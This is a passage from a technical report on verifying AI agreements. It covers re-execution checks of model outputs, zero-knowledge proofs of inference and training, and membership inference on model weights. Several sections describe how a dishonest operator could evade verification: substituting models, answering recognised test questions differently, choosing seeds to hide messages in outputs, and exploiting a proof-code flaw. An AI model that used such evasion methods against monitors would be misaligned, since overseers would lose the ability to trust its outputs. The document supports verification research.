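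It would take less computation to re-execute random segments, as in proof-of-learning, and call in the referee only when the hashes differ. A neutral country could then repeat the disputed operation on a modest computer, which would stop a Prover from dismissing a false result as rounding noise. The referee still could not tell whether a wrong number came from a lie or a faulty chip. In Verde, the referee also knows the model's design, starting weights and training data, so rival states would have to keep the referee inside a guarded facility.

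### Measuring the noise in a model's answers

Re-execution is easier for inference (running a finished model to produce answers). A model generates an answer one token at a time, but a Verifier that already has the answer can run all its tokens through the model at once. Karvonen and colleagues note that chips often process tokens three to five times faster this way.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before its output. Every 32 tokens, the Prover records the last layer's 128 largest activations, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The Verifier re-runs the model on the same text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in scale. It rejects the record if more than 38 do, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

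Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and substituting another model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or missed cheats, but they set the thresholds after examining some of the same honest runs, which makes the lack of false alarms weaker evidence. They also expect small changes to the prompt or slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. Recording the activations took about a quarter of a millisecond per token for a model with 13 billion parameters.

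A more serious weakness for a treaty is that TOPLOC does not show which model wrote the text. An unapproved model could write an answer, and the approved model could then process it to produce genuine activations. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the record proves only that the activations match the text.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. A model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

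zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

A number called the seed determines all the noise, so a Verifier that knows the seed can work out which token the model should choose. Suppose T is 1, "cat" scores 5.0 with noise of 0.3, and "dog" scores 4.6 with noise of 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the model should write "dog". If the record has "cat", the Verifier notes a gap of 0.2. Rounding can reverse a near tie but rarely produces a large gap. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

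The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs. The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several hardware setups. The scores cover only thresholds that raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Working memory compressed to 8 bits | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
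|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The last column shows that a wide tolerance can hide a small change completely. When the Verifier used the same chips and software as the Prover, it detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. An agreement should therefore give the Verifier matching hardware where possible.

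A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within four tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it cannot verify who wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

### Does the site serve only the declared model?

Checking the claim "these chips serve only the approved model" begins with the Prover committing to the model's weights and to a log of prompts, answers and seeds. The Verifier picks log entries at random, and a guarded machine re-runs them. Someone also has to confirm that the log matches the answers that left the building. Amodo is building a pilot for this that combines DiFR with network taps.

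Answers from an entirely different model should be quick to detect, since 100 tokens were enough to detect the right model run with the wrong seed. A small alteration takes thousands of tokens to detect, and it is harder to find if the Prover applies it to only a few answers, because the honest answers dilute the evidence. The sample also has to come from real traffic, because a Prover that recognised test questions could answer those with the approved model and everything else with another.

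Proving that the chips do nothing else is harder. Re-execution can check the answers in the log, but a secret training run might send nothing out of the building for months. The Verifier would have to estimate how much chip time the logged answers required and ask what the chips did with the rest of their time.

Some common ways of speeding up inference also complicate the check. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline how a Verifier could re-run this process if the server recorded which tokens the main model had replaced, but have not tested this method.

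### How much could the answers hide?

A Prover might use ordinary-looking answers to smuggle out stolen weights or the results of a forbidden computation. Fixing the seed leaves little room for this. Karvonen and colleagues mention that this approach might detect hidden messages, but they do not calculate how much data could still get through.

Their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the Verifier accepts any record in which at most 2% of the tokens differ from its own, and each differing token has three plausible alternatives. The most that a long record could hide, in bits per token, is about

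−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ 3 ≈ 0.17.

The first two terms count the ways to choose which tokens differ, and the last counts the choices at those positions. An unchecked token from a vocabulary of 65,536 could carry 16 bits. A copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would fit into 70 billion unchecked tokens but would need about 6.5 trillion checked ones.

The limit is much less effective against short messages, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 1,500 checked tokens. The limit also holds only if the Prover cannot choose the seeds. Otherwise, the Prover could try different seeds until the correct answer happened to carry its message. If the hardware repeated its results exactly and the Verifier set the seeds, re-running every token would detect any change made to hide a message.

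### Testing from outputs alone

A Verifier that can only send prompts and read the answers has to rely on statistics. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the Verifier sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the declared model, then tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The Verifier does not need to see the weights, but someone has to run the trusted copy.

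*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. The answers that one reseller sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify that a reseller serves the right model, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

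Each test in the study allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests on an honest site would have about a 64% chance of raising at least one. Statistical tests can also miss small changes. Karvonen and colleagues report that a related method, which compares each answer with about 100 from a trusted copy, could not reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original. They also showed that a provider could adjust the temperature to defeat a simpler test based on how probable the tokens are on average.

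When the weights are public, a Verifier can check answers by re-running the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each and setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise. Two companies' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three diverged further. At least two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. If an agreement specified only the weights, the parties could dispute such cases, so the declaration should also include the prompt format and the software settings.

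### Is exact repetition already normal?

Engineers disagreed in 2026 about how much an agreement could rely on exact repetition. One critic argued that every part of the system has to support it, including mathematical libraries, communication between chips and the programs that load data. Some operations have no repeatable version, much of the software is closed, and any update can break exact repetition without warning. The critic expected that requiring exact repetition would slow permitted work as much as forbidden work and drive both to unmonitored chips.

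An engineer designing a verification system replied that widely used inference software already normally repeats its results exactly under fixed conditions. The inference code for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, gives the same results whatever the batch size. Developers want this even without verification, because it makes reinforcement learning more stable. The critic accepted the point for inference but maintained that training was much harder to repeat exactly.

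The Thinking Machines experiment produced 80 different answers because the conditions varied between runs, so it does not contradict the engineer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the same lab showed that kernels whose results don't depend on batch size remove much of the variation on fixed hardware. Without such kernels, the Prover can log the size of each batch, or its full contents for a mixture-of-experts model. Karvonen and colleagues still expect statistical tests to be necessary where providers use different chips and software.

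A Verifier can restart training from any checkpoint, which weakens the critic's argument that each step depends on the one before, so even a sample takes a lot of computation to re-check. But the demonstrations by Srivastava and by Arun and their colleagues used small models, and both groups left training across many chips to future work. Chips also fail during long runs, and if the software regroups the remaining ones, the order of the sums may change, so the training transcript would have to record every regrouping.

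The Prover would have to use repeatable arithmetic for the whole run, because it cannot know which segments the Verifier will choose. At the 67% overhead that Arun and colleagues measured for the smaller Llama model, a three-month training run would take five months.

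## What can zero-knowledge proofs show about a model?

Re-execution needs a second computer that holds the Prover's weights, and the Prover has to trust whoever controls it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover instead runs the model on its own chips and produces a short file, which the Verifier can check in seconds without seeing the weights. Rounding noise causes no disputes, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. But producing a proof can take a thousand times as long as the computation it covers.

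Most systems prove inference. The Prover publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, then proves that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output. This requires proving every operation in the model. The operations in each layer are mainly matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Turning weights into whole numbers

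Proof systems work in a finite field. For a prime number p, this is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps round at p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 gives 9. Division is exact. For example, 2 × 51 gives 1, so 51 serves as one half.

Weights are decimals, so the Prover has to convert them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, multiply each weight x by a fixed scale s, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by p:

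enc(x) = ⌊s × x⌋ mod p.

With a scale of s = 10 and a prime of p = 101, 0.37 becomes 3, and −0.2 becomes −2, which wraps around to 99. Real systems use a much finer scale and a much larger prime, about 2²⁵⁵ in this case.

A dishonest Prover can exploit this wrapping. In the small field, 30 × 4 gives 19, so a result that should exceed a limit can appear to stay below it. In *ZKBoost*, a system for proving the training of decision trees, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) warn that this weakness can affect machine-learning proofs in general. They address it with a range check, which proves that every number stayed within agreed bounds.

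### Committing to the weights

An ordinary hash would fix the weights, but the Prover also has to prove facts about them without disclosing them. Liang and colleagues use a commitment suited to this. For a row of weights w₁ to wₙ, the Prover publishes

C = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ + ρh.

Here g₁ to gₙ and h are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with its own rule for addition. ρ is a random number that, like the random string in an ordinary commitment, stops the Verifier from working out the weights by guessing likely values. Nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that give the same C.

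Committing to a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters takes 138 to 206 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. The Prover does this once per model and can reuse the commitment in every later proof.

### Proving a matrix product

Suppose the layer multiplies an input X by weights W to give Y. X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The Verifier wants to check that Y is correct without seeing W or repeating the multiplication.

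It can do this by checking one random blend of the entries. For any two numbers u and v, let

Y(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) × 19 + (1 − u)v × 22 + u(1 − v) × 43 + uv × 50.

Setting u and v to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries, and other values mix them. X(u, v) and W(u, v) blend the other two matrices in the same way. If Y is the true product, then for every u and v

Y(u, v) = X(u, 0) × W(0, v) + X(u, 1) × W(1, v).

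The sumcheck protocol tests this equation:

1. The Verifier picks u = 2 and v = 3 at random, and the Prover answers that Y(2, 3) = 100.
2. The Prover sends a polynomial that covers both terms of the sum: g(t) = X(2, t) × W(t, 3) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t².
3. The Verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. It then picks t = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 144, which is 43 in the field.
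5. The Prover uses its commitments to prove that X(2, 4) = 9 and W(4, 3) = 16. Their product is also 144, so the Verifier accepts.

If the Prover had put 51 in place of 50, Y(2, 3) would be 106, and the true polynomial would fail at step 3. The Prover would have to send a false polynomial, but two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two values of t, so the false one would pass the check with a probability of at most 2 in 101. The false entry could also drop out of the blend, for instance if the Verifier picked u = 0, but that is about as unlikely. With a prime near 2²⁵⁵, both chances are negligible.

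As written, the polynomial would reveal information about the weights, so in the full protocol the Prover masks it with random numbers that do not affect the check.

Sumcheck saves no work on a matrix this small. If each entry of Y were a sum of 4,096 products, the protocol would need 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. The Prover would send three numbers per round, or 36 in all. The Prover's extra work grows with the size of the matrices, which is far smaller than the number of multiplications needed to compute Y.

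The Verifier checks the claim about W against the commitment. X is the output of the previous layer, so the Prover proves the claim about X in the same way and works backwards to the input, which the Verifier already has. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false result passing the whole chain at about 1 in 10³⁸ under standard cryptographic assumptions, compared with a soundness error of 5% for the random audits of training records described earlier.

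### Looking up the nonlinear functions

ReLU is awkward to write as sums and products, so the two sides agree on a public table of its inputs and outputs. The Prover then shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

For whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table contains (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the layer applied ReLU to 2, −1 and 2. The Verifier picks a random number, say 10, and each pair becomes its input plus 10 times its output. The table turns into −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22, and the pairs in use turn into 22, −1 and 22. The Verifier then picks another random number, β, and the Prover uses sumcheck to show that

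1/(β + 22) + 1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22).

The left side has one term for each pair the layer used. The right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the layer used it. Commitments hide which entries the layer used. If the Prover had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, that pair would become 9, which is not in the table. The left side would then include 1/(β + 9) with no matching term on the right, so the two sides would be equal only at a few values of β.

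Tables grow quickly with input size. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 entries, and a 32-bit input needs more than 4 billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by splitting each input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, with a small table for each piece.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, use the same idea for softmax, the function that converts a model's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax relies on exponentials, which split neatly:

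e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07).

Three tables of ten entries each can replace one table of a thousand. Softmax also divides by a total, which is hard to prove, so the Prover instead shows that the results in each row add up to 1. Even with these shortcuts, Liang and colleagues estimate that softmax takes 56% to 64% of the proving time for models of about a billion parameters. Multiplication by the weight matrices, which takes up most of the computation when a model runs normally, accounts for only about a tenth of the proving time.

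### How long does it take to prove an answer?

Sun and colleagues built the first system designed for large language models. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, aimed at customers who suspect that a provider has quietly switched to a smaller model. DeepProve, a later system, proves a whole generated text at once instead of starting again for each new token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the times that the developers report:

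| System | What it proves | Model | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT | One pass over a short text | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute |

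The zkLLM proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes, and the Verifier can check it in one to three seconds. The pass takes about 2 × (13 × 10⁹) × 2,048 = 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, so at 40% of peak it would finish the pass in about 0.4 seconds. Generating the proof therefore takes roughly 1,900 times as long as the computation.

Xia and colleagues also ran some of the systems themselves. In their tests, DeepProve reached 57 tokens a minute on the 270-million-parameter model, close to the 64 that its developers report for the same settings, but it failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration. For zkLLM, they timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated that all 32 would take 25.5 minutes. That is nearly twice the published time for a model almost twice as large, though their hardware and software differed somewhat from the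 original setup.

Their tests also revealed a fault that matters more to a Verifier than speed. The reworked public version of zkLLM that they used did not tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. The fault is in that code and does not affect the mathematics. But a treaty would rely on code, so each side would have to inspect the proof software as carefully as physicists inspect an information barrier.

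Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The Prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the model. For a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the software has to process one layer at a time to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

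Better engineering may not bring quick gains. Xia and colleagues made four optimizations to the zkLLM software, but some saved time and others added it, and the proving time for one layer stayed at 29 seconds. Changing the proof system might help more. In a blog post, a vendor claims that a system called Attestable reaches 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That would be about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM on a larger model, but the claim has not been peer-reviewed.

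### Proving that training took place as declared

A proof of training establishes the stronger claim that a declared training algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produces the committed weights. It must cover the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of every training step.

The first practical proofs of training, in 2023, handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about 1,000 parameters. A year later, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, which can prove the training of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove one training iteration, and that the Verifier checks the proof in 0.13 seconds. At that pace, proving the 78,000 steps of the original proof-of-learning experiment would take more than two years. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep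 Learning* reports about one minute per update for networks of similar size, so proving the same number of steps would still take almost two months.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove if it changes few weights. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each one. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves complete LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters while hiding both the weights and the data. Each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

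Xia and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, later found that proving took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step. Their proving times were similar to the earlier ones, so the ratios differ mostly because of the time they give for an ordinary step. At a ratio of 11,100, a 253-second proof implies a step of 0.02 seconds. But a LoRA step takes about four operations per weight per token, so an A100 would need at least about 0.18 seconds for a step on 2,048 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model. The earlier ratio of a thousand is therefore probably closer to the true figure for a whole step.

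A chain of such proofs could show that a model came from an approved one by a known number of fine-tuning steps. A thousand steps would take up to three days to prove on one chip, and several chips could share the work. The chain would not show how the developer trained the approved model. Pre-training changes every weight at every step, and proving a whole frontier run this way is far from feasible.

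The Prover could instead commit to its intermediate results during training and prove only the steps the Verifier later picks. Xia and colleagues list this as an open research problem, because committing to so much data slows training and uses storage. The proofs would replace re-execution in a random audit. At 249 seconds each, proving the 299 checks in the earlier audit example would take about 21 hours on one chip, and nobody outside the Prover's data centre would handle a checkpoint.

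Like a proof-of-learning record, a proof of training could describe a legitimate training run that leads to the same weights instead of the run the state actually carried out. It therefore needs the same safeguards, such as commitments made before training starts and some link to the chips that did the work.

### Proving a score on questions chosen afterwards

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each training step by proving something about the finished model:

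1. The two sides agree on the architecture and on a formula for the score, and the Verifier sets the range of acceptable scores.
2. The Prover commits to the weights.
3. The Verifier chooses the test texts and sends them to the Prover.
4. The Prover runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score.

Because the weights are fixed by step 3, the Prover cannot train the model on the test or substitute another model. The score can be the model's loss on the texts, its accuracy on labelled questions, or the difference in loss between two groups of texts. It can also be the loss on a single document, where an unusually low value suggests the model has memorised it. The time needed to prove a score does not depend on how long the training run was.

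Liang and colleagues report proving times for 512 tokens of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion, all on one A100. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They got the proving times by timing each kind of operation separately, on made-up numbers, and adding up the results. For the nonlinear functions, they estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Even at the reported times, a test of 1,000 questions with 512 tokens each would need about 36 hours of A100 time for the 13-billion-parameter model.

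PoT ("proof of training") checks whether a model's score falls within an agreed range, not how the developer trained the model. A model trained with ten times the permitted computation would pass if its score fell within that range. Liang and colleagues say that their certificate does not guarantee a model's safety or origin. The method can support a claim such as "this model scores below the agreed limit on a test of weapons knowledge", but not "this run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP".

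The Prover also sees the test questions and could train later models on them, so the Verifier can use each set only once. If the questions are dangerous, as with the secret list of pathogen documents, the Verifier may be unwilling to send them.

### Is the proved model the one in use?

Proofs usually cover a fixed-point copy of the model, in which the Prover has multiplied every weight by a chosen scale factor and rounded the result to a whole number. Developers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, so the copy differs slightly from the model that customers use.

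The average difference can be tiny. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that 16-bit lookup tables change a model's perplexity, a measure based on its loss, by less than 0.0001, although the system has so far proved only small blocks of a model. Melissaris and colleagues trained fixed-point decision trees that came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary ones. Even when the averages are this close, a Verifier could find that the proved copy and an honest Prover's live model answer the same question differently.

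A developer could avoid this by giving customers the fixed-point model itself. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that small language models behave almost the same with 12-bit whole numbers, but they consider it an open question whether training would work as well. Otherwise the Verifier needs a proof system that handles floating-point arithmetic, or a statistical test to link the fixed-point copy to the live model.

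*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a valid proof of inference does not establish how much computation the model needed to produce its answer, so the proof is also limited evidence of the model's size. A Verifier that used proved answers to account for a data centre's chip time could therefore overestimate how long the chips had spent producing them, and miss time that the Prover had spent on something else.

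Two assumptions behind these systems fit companies better than states. Sun and colleagues treat the model's architecture as public, whereas a state may want to keep it secret. They also assume that the Verifier is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but may try to learn extra information. The Fiat-Shamir transform, a standard technique, removes much of the need for this second assumption. It derives the Verifier's random choices from a hash of the Prover's earlier messages, so the Verifier can't manipulate them. The proof then becomes a single file that other countries can also check.

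### Claims that depend on outside judgment

The scores described so far come from a formula, but some claims need a judgment from outside the computer. For example, a biologist or a laboratory would have to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call any such outside source an oracle. They prove that a Prover cannot always show that secret data passes a check involving an oracle without revealing the data.

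The proof uses an idealised oracle that gives random answers. Suppose there are about a million possible molecules and a laboratory can run 20 tests, with each molecule having an even chance of passing each test. On average, about one molecule will pass all 20. The Prover claims to know such a molecule and wants to keep its structure secret.

A dishonest Prover could pick any molecule, pretend that it had passed all of the laboratory's tests, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. Its messages would be identical to those of an honest Prover whose molecule had passed. The Verifier could tell the two apart only by asking the real laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure, so any procedure that reliably detects the cheating must also reveal the structure.

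Giving the Verifier much more time does not help, and neither does debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. But the result rules out only a method that works for every possible check. Real experts are more predictable than a random oracle, so some checks might still be possible.

Chiesa and colleagues also got around the problem by having the oracle sign its answers. The Prover submits the molecule to the laboratory, which signs each question together with its result. The Prover then proves in zero knowledge that it holds valid signatures on 20 passing results for the same molecule. The Verifier needs only the laboratory's public key. Chiesa and colleagues proved that this works for any check of this kind if secure hash functions exist.

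The signer sees the secret data, and the Verifier has to trust it to sign only genuine answers and to guard its key. The signer could be a person, a laboratory or, for digital checks, trusted hardware. In the pathogen example, a biologist could grade the model's answers and sign the grades, and an inference proof could show that the committed weights produced those answers. She would see the answers but not the weights, so the Prover would expose much less than in a full inspection. The two states would still have to agree on which biologist to use. The Verifier might fear that the Prover had bribed or threatened her, and the Prover might fear that she would tell the Verifier what she had read.

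## What do finished weights reveal about training?

A zero-knowledge proof can show how a committed model performs, but evidence about how the developer trained it still comes mostly from the Prover's own records. An inspector who doubts those records can look for traces of training in the finished weights. These traces sometimes show that the developer trained on a particular text, but they cannot show that the developer used nothing else. They also give only a loose estimate of how much computation the training used.

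### Estimating the computation

An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters exactly by reading off the size of every matrix. A small text model in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), for example, has four blocks, each with four matrices of 384 × 384 and two of 384 × 1,536, for a total of about 7.1 million weights. An inspector who can only send prompts has to rely on the Prover's declaration or a proof about the committed weights.

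The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D also includes the number of training tokens, which can't be worked out from the size of the model. A common rule for making the best use of computation is 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with 70 billion parameters would train on 1.4 trillion tokens and use 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴. The same model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, would use about six times the ceiling, but its file would be the same size.

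The model's loss gives a further clue. Scaling laws relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of text, often in the form

L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to earlier training runs. Suppose b is 0.3, so that ten times as much text halves the last term. If that term is 0.16 after 1.4 trillion tokens and the other two add up to 1.78, the loss is 1.94. After 14 trillion tokens it is 1.86. A tenfold difference in computation has changed the loss by only 4%, and cleaner text or a better architecture could have the same effect. The inspector also does not know the right constants for a rival's secret methods.

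Distillation further weakens the link between a model's ability and the computation used to train it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens written by a much stronger model takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The resulting model may do far better on tests than other models trained with so little computation, so an inspector who judged by its scores would overestimate the computation used.

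Statistics such as the spread of the weights in each layer also change during training. But they depend on the starting weights, the learning rate and other settings, so an inspector would need to know these to work out the number of training steps from the statistics.

### Did the developer use this text?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Like the memorisation test for checkpoints, it looks for an unusually low loss, which can indicate that the model trained on the text. But some texts are easier to predict than others, so a low loss alone is weak evidence.

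Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by training reference models on different random parts of a dataset, so that each text is in the training data of some models but not others. The inspector can then see whether the suspect model's loss on a text is closer to the losses of the models trained on that text or to those of the models that weren't.

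For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test membership inference on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by the chance that a text used in training scores higher than an unused one, so guessing would give 0.5. When each model saw its text once, at 20 tokens per parameter, the best result was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the result for the largest model was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, and the result for a 44-million-parameter model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained twice on half as much text.

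Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly for one model, 713 had been in its training data. Since half of the candidate texts were in the training data, a text in the training data was about 2.5 times as likely to be flagged this strongly as a text outside it. If a Verifier initially put the chance that a document was in the training data at 1%, the flag would raise that estimate to only about 2.4%. The method also needs the architecture, the training set-up and text from the same source. Using 128 reference models of similar size would take over a hundred times the computation of the run under investigation.

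### Why early results looked better

Several earlier tests seemed to succeed without reference models. Researchers often evaluated them on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 served as text used in training, and pages from after the start of 2023 as unused text. A test could therefore score well by recognising the period a page came from.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* how much the dates helped distinguish supposedly used pages from the others. Their classifier used only the words on each page, not the language model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the supposedly used pages, while the best published membership test identified 43.2%. Similar classifiers beat the published results on seven other collections.

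*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem. Min-K%, a well-known test, scored about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 when the Wikipedia pages used in training and the unused pages came from the same period. When the researchers replaced WikiMIA's older pages with other older pages, so that neither group was in the training data, the test again scored 0.7.

### Testing a whole dataset

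Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which combines the weak signals from many texts. The inspector needs a suspect dataset, a comparable set that the developer certainly did not use, and the model's loss on each text. The inspector runs many membership tests on half of each set and learns which tests separate the two sets. A statistical test on the other halves then shows whether the sets differ by more than chance.

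The researchers tried this on Pythia models, whose training data is public. With 1,000 texts and a threshold that allows a 10% chance of a false alarm, the method detected the training data in every part of the collection. It raised no false alarms when neither set had been used in training.

Finding a comparable unused set is the difficult part. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled one author's blog posts and fine-tuned a model on some of them. They then tested one set of unseen posts against another. The test wrongly indicated training in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less, because small differences in topic looked like signs of training.

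Zhao and colleagues address this by training a generator on the suspect posts and having it write the comparison text. They then compare two classifiers that distinguish real posts from generated ones. One uses only the words, and the other also uses the suspect model's scores. They count the result as evidence of training only if the second classifier does better. They report that this method detects training data with few false alarms.

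Other methods need less access or give more detailed answers. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) needs only the words a model produces, but the inspector must be able to fine-tune the model briefly on some of the suspect data. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) estimates what share of a dataset the developer used. For one image generator, its estimates were off by about six percentage points on average.

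All these tests are less reliable on near-copies. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unused items that resemble used ones. If a Prover trained on a public article that summarised a secret pathogen report, a test might wrongly flag the report. Tests can also miss sensitive content in the training data, since a paraphrase can keep that content without matching the original wording (*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, 2026).

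### Marks planted in advance

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the false-alarm rate of an ordinary membership test on a commercial model, because that would require training the same model again without the disputed text. Comparing the text with unpublished drafts does not solve the problem. Many web pages mention Harry Potter, so a model that had never trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than a name discarded from the drafts.

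A random mark avoids this difficulty. Suppose the Verifier picks one of 1,000 possible strings at random and hides it in a secret document. If it later suspects that the Prover stole the document and trained on it, it measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. Because the string was picked at random, it has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss if the model wasn't trained on the document. The Verifier knows this false-alarm rate without training another model, but it has to plant the mark before the theft, and the Prover may remove it.

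Watermarks spread a similar signal through the wording of a text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting training on watermarked text 73.4% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when that text made up 10% of a 7-billion-parameter model's training data. At those rates, a positive result would raise the probability that a model was trained on the text from 1% to about 43%. But a rival's secret documents would make up far less than 10% of a frontier model's training text.

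Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as sound evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage by chance. Such evidence is often unavailable. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 texts they had correctly flagged, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Working back from weights to text

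An inspector with no particular text to test for can try to find out what kind of text the developer used. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* for fine-tuned models whose original weights were also available. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. Their method searches a large public collection for texts that would move the original model in the same direction if it were trained on them, and uses the fine-tuned model to label those texts.

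They then trained new models on 1,000 of the selected texts and compared them with models trained on random texts and on the real data:

| Task | Random texts | Texts selected from the weights | Real data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting news articles, accuracy | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries, accuracy | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews, accuracy | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Predicting web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

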